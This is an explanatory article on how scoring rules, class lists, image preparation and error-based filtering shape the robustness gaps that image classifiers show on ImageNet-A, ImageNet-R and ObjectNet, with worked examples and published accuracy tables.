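# How evaluation choices change measured robustness gaps on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

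## The three test sets and the parts of a robustness gap

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Since the early 2010s it has been the standard test for image classifiers, which are programs that name an object in a picture. Classifiers that do well on ImageNet's own photographs often do much worse on pictures of the same kinds of object from elsewhere. Researchers have built shift sets to measure this drop. A shift set is a test set that covers ImageNet classes but draws its images from a different source or selection. Three of the best known are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

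The robustness gap is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images minus its accuracy on a shift set, in percentage points. A classifier that correctly names 80% of ImageNet photographs and 50% of those in a shift set has a gap of 30 points. Researchers often quote the gap as a measure of how fragile a classifier is. Its size also depends on the scoring, so two careful people can get different gaps from the same classifier and photographs.

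### From a photograph to a score

In most research papers, "ImageNet" means the version that an annual competition settled on in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs (50 for each class) and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Because researchers don't have those labels, they commonly use the validation photographs as the test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) does for most of its experiments. "Ordinary ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on these 50,000 validation photographs.

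Some classes are everyday categories such as "banana" or "broom", while 120 are much narrower, each covering a single breed of dog. The organisers chose the classes so that none contains another. They gave each photograph exactly one label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much.

A classifier trained on ImageNet turns the pixels of an image into 1,000 scores called logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these powers over all classes. The order of the classes stays the same, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable, and the classifier gives it as the answer.

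Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is the classifier's first answer, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five. Russakovsky and colleagues explain the more lenient rule with a photograph that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". Nothing in the picture indicates which one the annotators had in mind, so the competition allowed five guesses and counted the image as correct if any matched the label. Top-1 and top-5 error ranked the competition's entries in the same order, but the two accuracies differ greatly. The *resnet50* page of the software library PyTorch lists a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that much of this literature uses as its reference model, at 76.13% top-1 and 92.86% top-5.

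The same page describes how to prepare a test image. The software resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the central square of 224 by 224 pixels, called the centre crop. For a photograph in the common 4:3 shape, this removes about 43% of the picture's area, so an object near the edge of the frame may be partly or completely cut off.

Two papers that both report "ResNet-50" may use models whose ImageNet accuracy differs by nearly five points, because PyTorch offers two sets of weights for that design. The second set, trained with a newer recipe, reaches 80.86% top-1 accuracy with a slightly different resizing step.

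### The three shift sets

**ImageNet-A.** Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Adversarial examples are usually images that someone has altered to make a model fail, but these photographs are unaltered. They wanted to test classifiers on harder scenes than ImageNet's, which tend to be simple close-ups. A ResNet-50 labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin. It also labelled a dragonfly as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby.

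**ImageNet-R.** The R stands for renditions. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, embroideries and sketches. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, so renditions are mostly absent from the training data. People recognise a line drawing of a lighthouse about as readily as a photograph, but a classifier that relies on the texture of real stone and glass may not. ImageNet-R measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when the natural textures are gone.

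**ObjectNet.** In 2019 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. Random instructions set the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), the camera angle (three options) and the object's rotation (fifty options). The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. At the average of about 160 images per class, an ordinary ImageNet classifier can be right on roughly 18,000 of the images. The random instructions serve as experimental controls for regularities that a classifier can exploit in most collections, such as chairs standing upright in living rooms. A chair in ObjectNet may lie on its back in a bathroom. The objects are otherwise fairly easy to make out, as most sit near the centre of the picture with little in front of them.

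### A difference of two accuracies

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, write the accuracy of a model f on the standard test set as acc₁(f) and its accuracy on the shift set as acc₂(f). In that notation the robustness gap is

gap(f) = acc₁(f) − acc₂(f).

They also assume that if people have checked both test sets and kept only correctly labelled images, an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap, because the images in the second set can still be classified correctly. On this view, a large gap reflects a fault in the classifier.

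The notation is compact, and it hides most of the decisions. Each accuracy depends on the model and on four other things:

accuracy(f; images, allowed answers, label rule, image preparation).

The images are the photographs the tester runs the model on, and they determine which classes the test covers. The allowed answers are the classes whose logits are compared to select the model's prediction. The label rule determines when an answer counts as correct, and the preparation is everything done to a photograph before the model processes it. The gap is the difference between two accuracies, each of which depends on these four choices, so it depends on eight choices in all.

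Suppose a photograph in ImageNet-A is labeled "lemon", and a classifier's largest logits for it are 11.2 for "orange", 10.9 for "lemon" and 7.5 for "tennis ball". Under 1,000-way scoring, which allows any ImageNet class as the answer, the classifier answers "orange" and the photograph counts as an error. Restricted scoring compares only the logits of the classes in the shift set. "Orange" is not one of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, so "lemon" has the largest remaining logit and the photograph counts as a success. If five in every hundred photographs behave like this one, switching to restricted scoring on the shift set alone narrows the gap by five percentage points, even though the classifier and its logits are unchanged.

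The label rule can do the same. Top-5 scoring would count the lemon as correct whichever answers were allowed. With the standard ResNet-50, moving only the ImageNet side from top-1 to top-5 would widen any gap by 16.7 points. Nobody would make that mistake in a careful paper, but the label rule can also differ in less visible ways. ObjectNet has a "chair" class. ImageNet doesn't, but it has "rocking chair" and "folding chair". Someone therefore has to write a class mapping, a table of the ImageNet answers that count as correct for each ObjectNet class. A stricter or looser table changes the ObjectNet accuracy but not the ImageNet accuracy.

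Unlike rules about answers, preparation changes the logits themselves. If the lemon is at the edge of the frame, the centre crop may remove it, and no rule about answers can recover it. A box crop, which trims the image to a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object, would keep the lemon in the image. ObjectNet also requires its own preparation step, because every image has a one-pixel red border that marks it as test material and that the tester must remove first.

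The choice of images most obviously affects ImageNet accuracy, which a tester can measure on all 50,000 validation photographs or only on those in the classes that the shift set contains. Accuracy on the smaller selection is the matched-class baseline, and it can differ from accuracy on all 1,000 classes because some classes are easier than others.

Making the same evaluation choice for ordinary images and a shift set makes the comparison fairer, but the choice can still change the size of the gap. If a classifier has 92% accuracy on ordinary images and 36% on a shift set, a more lenient scoring rule can add at most 8 points to the first score but up to 64 to the second. Applying the lenient rule to both sets can therefore shrink the gap considerably.

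### The first published gaps

All three founding papers used a matched-class baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a DenseNet-121 network scored around 2% on ImageNet-A, a drop of approximately 90%. The drop must be in percentage points, because a fall from about 92% to 2% is 90 points but 98% of the starting value. In the same paper, a ResNeXt-50, a relative of the ResNet-50, scored 89.22% on ordinary images of the 200 classes and 1.31% on ImageNet-A, a gap of 87.9 points.

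The published figures for ImageNet-R are error rates. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images in the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, so its accuracies were 92.1% and 36.1%, a gap of 56.0 points. The larger ResNet-152 had a gap of 51.9 points.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet, in both top-1 and top-5. Newer networks scored higher on both test sets, but the gap did not narrow. Within ObjectNet, accuracy varied by about 15 points with the background, 20 with the rotation and 15 with the viewpoint, and they concluded that these three factors explain much of the drop. They also called the use of such classifiers in safety-critical applications suspect.

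They compare these results with a preliminary human figure of around 95%, from seven annotators. The comparison is inexact because the annotators said which objects were present in a scene, whereas the classifiers had to produce one particular label. The human result is good evidence that the objects are recognisable, but weaker evidence of what a perfect classifier would score under the paper's procedure.

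The size of a gap can mislead even when the scoring is sound. In the ImageNet-R results, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training (training on images altered to provoke errors) had a gap of 43.5 points, against 56.0 for the plain network. Yet it was less accurate on the renditions, at 31.4% against 36.1%. Its gap was smaller because its accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen even further, to 74.9%. Another ResNet-50, trained with two methods of distorting its training images (DeepAugment and AugMix), had a similar gap of 45.2 points, but in this case the gap shrank because accuracy on renditions rose to 46.8% while accuracy on ordinary images was almost unchanged at 92.0%.

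Effective robustness is an attempt to separate such cases. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve through the results of 78 standard models, which gives the accuracy on a shift set that one would expect from a model's ImageNet accuracy. They call this expected value β(acc₁(f)), and define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, no matter how large its gap is. A positive value means the model does better on the shift set than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

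The first published gaps are out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of models trained on billions of images with captions. These models compare a picture with written class names, so a tester can use any list of names as the possible answers without further training. The table gives top-1 accuracy for three model sizes, with the gap from full ImageNet accuracy in parentheses.

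| Image encoder | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet, 113 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 78.4% | 62.4% (16.0) | 88.7% (−10.3) | 71.9% (6.5) |
| 0.3 billion parameters | 83.5% | 89.0% (−5.5) | 95.2% (−11.7) | 84.7% (−1.2) |
| 1.9 billion parameters | 85.4% | 92.6% (−7.2) | 96.5% (−11.1) | 88.2% (−2.8) |

For the largest model, all three gaps are negative. Much of the progress is real, because a change of scoring rule could not raise accuracy from 2% to 92.6%. The negative gaps are less reliable evidence of progress, because the ImageNet accuracy covers all 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, while the other accuracies cover only 200 or 113. *Perception Encoder* also reports that the largest model scores 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes. Subtracting that from the same ImageNet accuracy of 85.4% gives an ObjectNet gap of 6.4 points instead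 of −2.8.

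## How the classes and images of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R were chosen

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each have 200 classes, but not the same 200. Photographs were chosen for ImageNet-A partly based on the errors of ResNet-50 networks, while images were chosen for ImageNet-R using human judgement, so a ResNet-50's robustness gap means something different on each dataset.

### Why 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ImageNet-A to contain only errors they call egregious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, so they looked for 200 classes that a classifier should not confuse. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is more forgivable, because ImageNet has a separate class for each of these small breeds but few people can tell them apart.

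ImageNet-A also leaves out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes whose appearance has changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", coarse classes such as "spiral", and classes that often form the backdrop of a picture, such as "valley". Overlapping classes were another problem, because a single photograph of a bathroom could show a sink, a medicine cabinet, a pill bottle and a band-aid, all of which are ImageNet classes, and no single label would be right. Sometimes one class from an overlapping group was kept. For example, ImageNet-A includes "bee" but not "honeycomb", "bee house" or "bee eater".

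ImageNet-A still includes some similar classes, such as the common iguana and the agama, which are both lizards, and the go-kart and the golf cart, so not every error on it is a gross one. But dropping the most confusable classes makes ImageNet's own images easier to classify, and ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on its images of the 200 remaining classes. Since the gap can't exceed this accuracy, the choice of classes also raises the largest possible gap.

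For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same reason and added some practical ones. A few ImageNet classes, such as "triceratops", already contain many renditions, so they would be a poor test of unfamiliar styles. Other classes have too few renditions to collect; pictures of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than pictures of radiators. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would also have had to decide whether a cartoon dog was a Norwich or a Norfolk terrier, and many of the labels would have been unreliable.

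ImageNet-R's classes were chosen by how many renditions were available, so the dataset favours things that people like to draw, carve and embroider, such as strawberries. These may have more distinctive shapes than the average ImageNet class. If so, a network that has learned shapes would do better on ImageNet-R than on renditions of the other ImageNet classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-R doesn't establish how well a network would recognise renditions of excluded classes such as radiators.

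### The ImageNet-A filter step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A in six steps:

1. They downloaded photographs whose labels or tags, supplied by users, matched one of the 200 classes. Their sources included iNaturalist, where people post sightings of animals and plants, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on the photographs. Both networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers then trained one of them further on the 200 classes alone (fine-tuning), while for the other they compared only 200 of its 1,000 logits.
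3. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. By convention these are the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. If any crop led to the correct answer, they removed the photograph.
4. They also removed it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, meaning its softmax probability.
5. They allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, to appear at most 15 times.
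6. Graduate students went through the remaining shortlist and selected images by eye.

In symbols, a photograph x of class y passes steps 3 and 4 only if

answerₘ(x, c) ≠ y for both networks m and all ten crops c, and pₘ(y | x) ≤ 0.15 for both networks m.

The two networks give 20 answers in total, and a photograph qualifies only if all 20 are wrong. This is much stricter than collecting every photograph that one network gets wrong on the centre crop. The confidence rule then removes photographs that the networks only narrowly get wrong. For example, a photograph of a Persian cat doesn't qualify if a network gives "lynx" 45% and "Persian cat" 40%, even though that answer is wrong. A photograph of a lemon that an ordinary ResNet-50 narrowly mistakes for an orange doesn't qualify either, because the filtering networks can't answer "orange".

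The researchers set the limit of 15 to get a wide variety of errors, because some confusions turned up far more often than others. ImageNet-A therefore isn't a random sample of ResNet-50's mistakes. A very common confusion can contribute no more images than a moderately common one, so the dataset can't show which errors a user would meet most often.

The last step took several months. The students memorised the classes so that they would notice when a photograph contained an object from a second class. In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), one of the creators of both datasets, defines the "high-quality" images the students were looking for as ones that show a single, recognisable instance of the target class.

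The dragonfly class shows how much the filter discards. The researchers downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, and 8,925 of them (11%) remained after filtering with the two networks. Limiting each confusion to 15 images left 1,452. The students chose 80 of these, about one in every thousand of the original photographs. With more time, they could have chosen hundreds more. Basart notes that a reviewer might look at over 1,000 images for one class.

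The shortlist of 1,452 images had at most 15 for each wrong answer, so the networks mistook dragonflies for at least 97 of the other 199 classes (1,452 ÷ 15 = 96.8). A network that gets a photograph wrong on all ten crops also gets it wrong on the centre crop, so either network would have misclassified at least 11% of the downloads in a standard centre-crop test. Some of those photographs may be poor or wrongly tagged, which is why the students had to look at them.

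### Why a ResNet-50 scores near zero

The two filtering networks should score 0% on ImageNet-A, because the researchers removed every photograph that either network classified correctly. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design again from a new random starting point, it scored only 2.17%.

Filtering can produce a low score of this kind even when the photographs are ordinary. A ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of ordinary images of the ImageNet-R classes wrong. If a new test set contained only those misclassified images, the same network would score 0% on it, with a gap of 92.1 points, although every image came from ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, then, the ImageNet-A gap is roughly its accuracy on ordinary images, and mainly measures how strict the filter was.

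Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how much ImageNet-A's images differ from ImageNet's, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images by the statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance was about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test photographs, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation photographs. Several factors contribute to this large difference. ImageNet-A's photographs came from other websites, had passed the filter, and covered 200 classes instead of 1,000. Comparing ImageNet-A with unfiltered downloads of the same classes would isolate the effect of the filter.

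The researchers estimate that their graduate students would label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, so most of the photographs are recognisable to people who know the classes. ImageNet-A is therefore good evidence that ResNet-50 misclassifies thousands of clear photographs, but it doesn't show how common such photographs are, because the filter removed nearly all the ones that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

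### How far other models depend on the filter

Classifiers other than ResNet-50 can score anything from 0 to 100%, but the filter affects them too. The accuracy of a model g on photographs that a model f has misclassified is

accuracy of g = 1 − P(g is wrong | f is wrong).

Suppose two models each misclassify 200 of the same 1,000 unfiltered photographs, so both are 80% accurate, and 120 of the photographs they get wrong are the same. If the tester keeps only the 200 photographs that the first model misclassified, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 40%, because it gets 80 of them right. Filtering with the second model instead reverses the scores, so the choice of filter determines which of two equally accurate models looks more robust.

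If the two models' errors were unrelated, the second model would score 80% on the filtered photographs. Actual scores on ImageNet-A are far lower, as this selection from Hendrycks and colleagues' 27 results shows.

| Model | Relation to ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | much older and simpler convolutional network | 1.77% |
| VGG-16 | older convolutional network | 2.63% |
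| DenseNet-121 | different convolutional network | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | same design | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | same family, three times as many layers | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | same design with an added component | 6.17% |
| Res2Net-50 | ResNet-50 with different building blocks | 14.59% |
| DeiT-small | vision transformer, no convolutions | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | larger vision transformer | 28.2% |

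Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that photographs chosen to fool one network also fool others, and that the networks share weaknesses. The upper half of the table supports this, since DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 were not used in the filtering and still fail on more than 97% of the images.

The claim needs some qualification for the lower half. Basart defines transfer as an unseen model performing about as well as the filtering model, not significantly better. DeiT-base scores 13 times as high as the new ResNet-50, which is hard to reconcile with that definition, although its score is still far below the 90% that ordinary classifiers reach on ordinary images.

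Resemblance to ResNet-50 can't explain the whole pattern. AlexNet is less like ResNet-50 than ResNet-152 is, yet it scores lower because it is a weak classifier that fails on most hard photographs, however they were selected. Training also affects the score. Hendrycks and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score to 11.41%, without changing its design, by first training it on about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. Using Mixup instead, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised the score to 6.6%. DeiT's training also included Mixup, so part of its lead over the older networks may come from training rather than from replacing convolutions.

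Changing a ResNet-50 does not always raise its score on ImageNet-A, even though the plain network scores only 2.17%. A ResNet-50 first trained to recognise scenes and then fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 1.56%, and one with adversarial training scored 1.68%. Since being different from the network used to filter the images is not enough to raise the score, the larger gains probably include some real improvement.

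Repeating the whole collection with DeiT-base as the filter in place of the ResNet-50s would show more clearly how much of the gain is real. DeiT-base would then score near zero by construction. If a ResNet-50 rose to 20 or 30%, most of the current 26-point gap between the two models would be an effect of the filter. If it stayed near 2%, almost all of DeiT-base's errors would be ones that a ResNet-50 also makes, and DeiT-base's lead on the present dataset would reflect greater ability. The original results fit either outcome, so small differences on ImageNet-A are weak grounds for ranking two models, especially when one is closely related to ResNet-50.

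### How people selected the renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues selected ImageNet-R without using any classifier's errors. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "origami" and "tattoo". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then kept the images that showed the object named in the search, such as a lighthouse for "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students checked for wrong labels and for images that fitted more than one class. The researchers also added line drawings from an earlier collection, leaving out mirrored duplicates, entirely black images and a "pirate ship" class that had been collected incorrectly.

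The way ImageNet-R was selected therefore didn't fix ResNet-50's score in advance, so its 36.1% accuracy is evidence about the network. The selection still affects the score, because workers kept only images they could recognise, and the mix of styles depends on the search words and on what Flickr users had posted. A set with more tattoos and fewer toys might give a different gap. But these choices don't target one model's failures, so ImageNet-R is a fairer basis than ImageNet-A for comparing ResNet-50 with other models.

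The ImageNet-R entry in the online dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, gives a different account. It includes a sentence fragment stating that the creators kept only images that ResNet-50 models misclassified. The same words appear in the ImageNet-A entry, where they are correct, so someone probably copied them from there. The claim also can't be true of ImageNet-R because a ResNet-50 classifies more than a third of the renditions correctly in published results, and filtering with that model would have removed those images.

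### Two class lists under one heading

*Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, gives two different lists of 200 classes, one after the other, under the heading "ImageNet-A Classes". The text introduces only the first as the ImageNet-A list, but it appears to be the wrong one. It includes "snow leopard", which the researchers give as an example of a class they avoided, and lacks "Persian cat", "lynx" and "American alligator", which they mention when describing ImageNet-A's photographs. The second list includes these three classes and leaves out "snow leopard".

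The first list is very probably ImageNet-R's. It includes "strawberry" and "pirate ship", which appear in the ImageNet-R paper's description of its collection and are not in the second list. This identification is based on the wording of the papers, but the folder names in the released datasets are authoritative, so the lists used for scoring should come from there.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, compared by class code, share 86 classes, including "bald eagle", "ambulance" and "banana", and each has 114 that the other lacks. ImageNet-R contains 31 dog breeds and ImageNet-A only five. The 31 include both the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which fits poorly with the aim of counting only egregious errors, because confusing the two would be a minor mistake.

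A classifier's gaps on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R can therefore differ partly because the datasets contain different classes. Restricting both datasets, and the ordinary photographs, to the 86 shared classes would remove that difference. Using the wrong class list distorts the results more. If a tester allowed only ImageNet-R's classes as answers on ImageNet-A, a classifier would get every image from the other 114 classes wrong. With equal numbers of images per class, its accuracy could not exceed 43%.

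## Counting only 200 of the model's 1,000 possible answers

A classifier can predict a class that isn't in the test set. A network trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 logits for every image in ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, but only 200 of those logits belong to classes in the dataset. Restricted scoring discards the other 800, while 1,000-way scoring keeps them.

### Restricted scoring step by step

For each image, the software does the following:

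1. It runs the classifier to obtain 1,000 logits.
2. It keeps the 200 logits that belong to the shift set's classes.
3. It takes the class with the largest of these as the answer.
4. It counts the image as correct if the answer matches the label.

Suppose an ImageNet-A photograph labeled "bee" shows a bee on a honeycomb. The table gives six invented logits for the photograph, and the other 994 are much lower.

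| Class | In ImageNet-A? | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| honeycomb | no | 12 |
| bee house | no | 11 |
| bee | yes | 10 |
| dragonfly | yes | 9 |
| bee eater | no | 8 |
| candle | yes | 5 |

Under 1,000-way scoring, the answer is "honeycomb", which is wrong. Restricted scoring leaves out "honeycomb" and compares "bee", "dragonfly", "candle" and the other classes in the set, whose logits are much lower, so the answer is "bee" and the photograph counts as correct. If the logit for "dragonfly" had been 10.5, the answer would have been wrong under both rules, because "dragonfly" is one of the 200 classes.

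Restricting the answers also changes the classifier's confidence. The softmax function gives "bee" a probability of 8.6% when it includes all six classes, but 72.7% when it includes only the three in ImageNet-A. Discarding the 800 classes before the softmax rather than after it therefore changes measures of confidence, but not top-1 accuracy.

When Lu, Osband and colleagues tested ResNets and related models on ImageNet-A in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), they discarded the logits for the other 800 classes before the softmax. The models' average confidence in their answers was 34% to 42%, and each model gave a wrong answer with over 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images. The candle that a ResNet-50 labeled a jack-o'-lantern with near certainty is therefore not a typical error.

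### Why restricted accuracy is never lower

Let S be the set of 200 classes, zₖ the logit for class k, and y the image's label, which is always in S. If an image is correct under 1,000-way scoring, then

z_y > zₖ for every other class k among the 1,000.

Every class in S is one of those 1,000, so z_y is also larger than every other logit in S, and restricted scoring gives the same correct answer. Restricted accuracy therefore can't be lower than 1,000-way accuracy on the same images. (This assumes that the software breaks exact ties between logits in the same way under both rules.)

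The reverse isn't true, as the bee shows. An image changes from wrong to right when its largest logit belongs to a class outside S and its label has the largest logit within S. The increase is therefore

restricted accuracy − 1,000-way accuracy = q × r,

where q is the share of images whose first answer falls outside the 200 classes, and r is the share of those images on which the label ranks first among the 200.

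Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 images right under 1,000-way scoring. On 250 of the others it picks a wrong class from among the 200, and on the remaining 150 it picks a class outside them. Under restricted scoring, the 250 stay wrong and only the 150 can become right, so restricted accuracy is between 60% and 75%. If the correct class ranks first among the 200 on 90 of those 150 images, restricted accuracy is 69%.

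The increase can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second classifier is 64% accurate under 1,000-way scoring and gives 6% of its answers from outside the 200 classes. Restricted scoring can correct only those answers, so the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 70%. A third classifier that is 60% accurate and gives 30% of its answers from outside the 200 classes would overtake it if restricted scoring corrected more than a third of those answers.

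Nobody seems to have published both the restricted and the 1,000-way score for the same model on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, but the proof limits the missing score. The newly trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A scored 2.17%. If that is a restricted score, its 1,000-way score is at most 2.17%, so the network fails on nearly every image under either rule. The vision transformer DeiT-base scored 28.2%, and its 1,000-way score could be anywhere from 0 to 28.2%, so the choice of rule could greatly change its lead over the ResNet-50.

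Applying restricted scoring to both ordinary images and the shift set can widen or narrow the robustness gap. The gap changes by the increase in accuracy on ordinary images minus the increase on the shift set. On ImageNet-A, restricted scoring can account for at most 2.17 points of the ResNet-50's score. If it also raised the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 82% to 90%, the gap would widen by at least 5.8 points. The increase could be larger on ImageNet-R, because a ResNet-50 gets more than a third of the renditions right. If accuracy rises more on renditions than on ordinary images, the gap narrows.

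Restricting the model's answers on only one of the two test sets biases the comparison. The measured gap can only shrink if the restriction applies just to the shifted images, and can only grow if it applies just to the ordinary images.

### What code and papers do

Restricted scoring is established practice for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Lu and colleagues describe it as the ImageNet-A paper's procedure, and one of the two networks that filtered ImageNet-A's photographs also used only 200 of its 1,000 logits. However, the README that Hendrycks and colleagues provide with ImageNet-A doesn't include a scoring rule, so someone who downloads the images without reading further could easily score all 1,000 classes.

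The validation script in timm, a large library of image classifiers, supports restricted scoring by accepting a list of valid labels and selecting only their logits. The notes on timm's published scores, *Validation and Benchmark Results*, compare results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with results on ordinary images of the same 200 classes. According to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, the maintainers updated these scores on 31 October 2025 and checked them with several versions of timm and PyTorch.

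Numbering the labels and restricting the answers are separate steps, and code may do only the first. TensorFlow numbers ImageNet-R's labels from 0 to 999, as in ImageNet. Apple's (2024) code for shift sets in its CoreNet library also converts labels to ImageNet's classes. With these labels, a tester can score all 1,000 answers directly. To restrict the answers, the tester must also select the 200 logits, then either renumber the labels from 0 to 199 in the same order or convert each answer back to ImageNet's numbering.

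Software that reads ImageNet-A's 200 folders in order will usually number them from 0 to 199, while the model's answers are numbered from 0 to 999. If the tester compares these numbers directly, nearly every image counts as wrong. The mistake is easy to miss on ImageNet-A because a ResNet-50 is expected to score near zero there. Running the same code on ordinary images of the 200 classes would reveal it, because ordinary classifiers should get about 90% of those right.

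*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet-R, restricting their answers to the 200 classes for both the renditions and the ordinary photographs. It reports the gap as a percentage of accuracy on the ordinary photographs rather than in points. The original ResNet-50 gap of 56.0 points would be 60.8% by this measure.

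In another experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues restricted the models to ten classes for a fair comparison with people, who chose from the same ten. A ResNet-50 scored 99.90% on unaltered photographs, although the standard version gets 76.13% of ImageNet's validation images right when choosing from all 1,000 classes. The short list accounts for only part of this difference, because the ten classes were also visually distinct. Even with ten possible answers, the network's accuracy fell to 26.17% when the researchers laid a dense geometric pattern over the photographs, while people stayed above 93%.

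### Overlapping classes and realistic use

The main argument for restricted scoring is that an answer from outside the 200 classes may be correct. The bee is on a honeycomb, for example, and the classifier has no information about which of the two the annotator meant. Other answers name a class that looks much like the labelled one. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats several pairs of ImageNet classes as interchangeable, including "breastplate" and "cuirass". A cuirass also covers the back, but most of the photographs show the armour from the front. ImageNet-A includes "breastplate" but not "cuirass", so 1,000-way scoring would count "cuirass" as an error even though it is a reasonable answer.

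Counting only 200 answers also suits the two datasets' focus on egregious errors, because allowing all 1,000 brings back many of the minor confusions that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid.

But restricted scoring discards any answer outside ImageNet-A's 200 classes, however unreasonable that answer is. If the classifier had ranked "snow leopard" first and "bee" second for the bee photograph, the photograph would still count as correct, because snow leopard isn't one of those classes.

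The argument for 1,000-way scoring is that it is closer to how people use a classifier. Restricted scoring rules out 800 classes in advance, but someone sorting holiday photographs doesn't know which classes are absent and would see every wrong answer. Restricted scoring would be more realistic where the possible answers are known, as with a checkout camera that only has to recognise the products the shop sells.

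Scoring a model on all 1,000 ImageNet classes still limits its possible answers. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph that OpenAI's GPT-4o labels "seagull". ImageNet has no seagull class, so every ImageNet classifier must give some other answer.

A third option is to keep all 1,000 answers but count the overlapping ones as correct. This would accept "honeycomb" for the bee and still reject "snow leopard". It takes more work, because someone has to decide which answers are acceptable for each class or photograph. Reporting both restricted and 1,000-way accuracy is much easier, since both come from the same logits. The difference between them would show how much the restriction changes that model's accuracy.

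### Models that answer in words

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and replies in words, so in ordinary use the tester has no 1,000 class logits to select from. The prompt can list the allowed answers, but the tester must then match each reply to a class.

Kisel and colleagues measured how much these scoring choices can change a model's accuracy on ordinary images, using ImageNet's own validation photographs. They did not measure the effect on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, so their results don't show how much it would change a robustness gap.

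One experiment used 625 photographs, one from each of 625 classes. The model had to choose either from four class names, always including the correct one, or from all 1,000. The researchers chose the three wrong names at random, by similarity of wording, or from the classes that EVA-02, a strong ImageNet classifier, tends to confuse with the correct one. The table gives accuracy measured against ImageNet's original labels.

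| Model | Four names, random | Four names, similar wording | Four names, often confused | All 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.62% | 95.86% | 90.66% | 74.69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.34% | 93.13% | 85.80% | 64.16% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.64% | 92.68% | 83.72% | 63.68% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.28% | 88.59% | 79.93% | 42.56% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do. The differences between columns are more informative. The four models are within 0.4 points of one another with random options, but the best is 32 points ahead of the worst with all 1,000 names. A test with random options would therefore be a poor way to compare these models, and could also hide much of the difference between ordinary and unusual photographs.

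Restricted scoring uses the same 200 classes for every image, whereas a multiple-choice test pairs each correct answer with a new set of wrong ones. If the wrong options for a photo of a bee are "candle", "ambulance" and "banana", a model can answer correctly without being able to tell a bee from any other insect.

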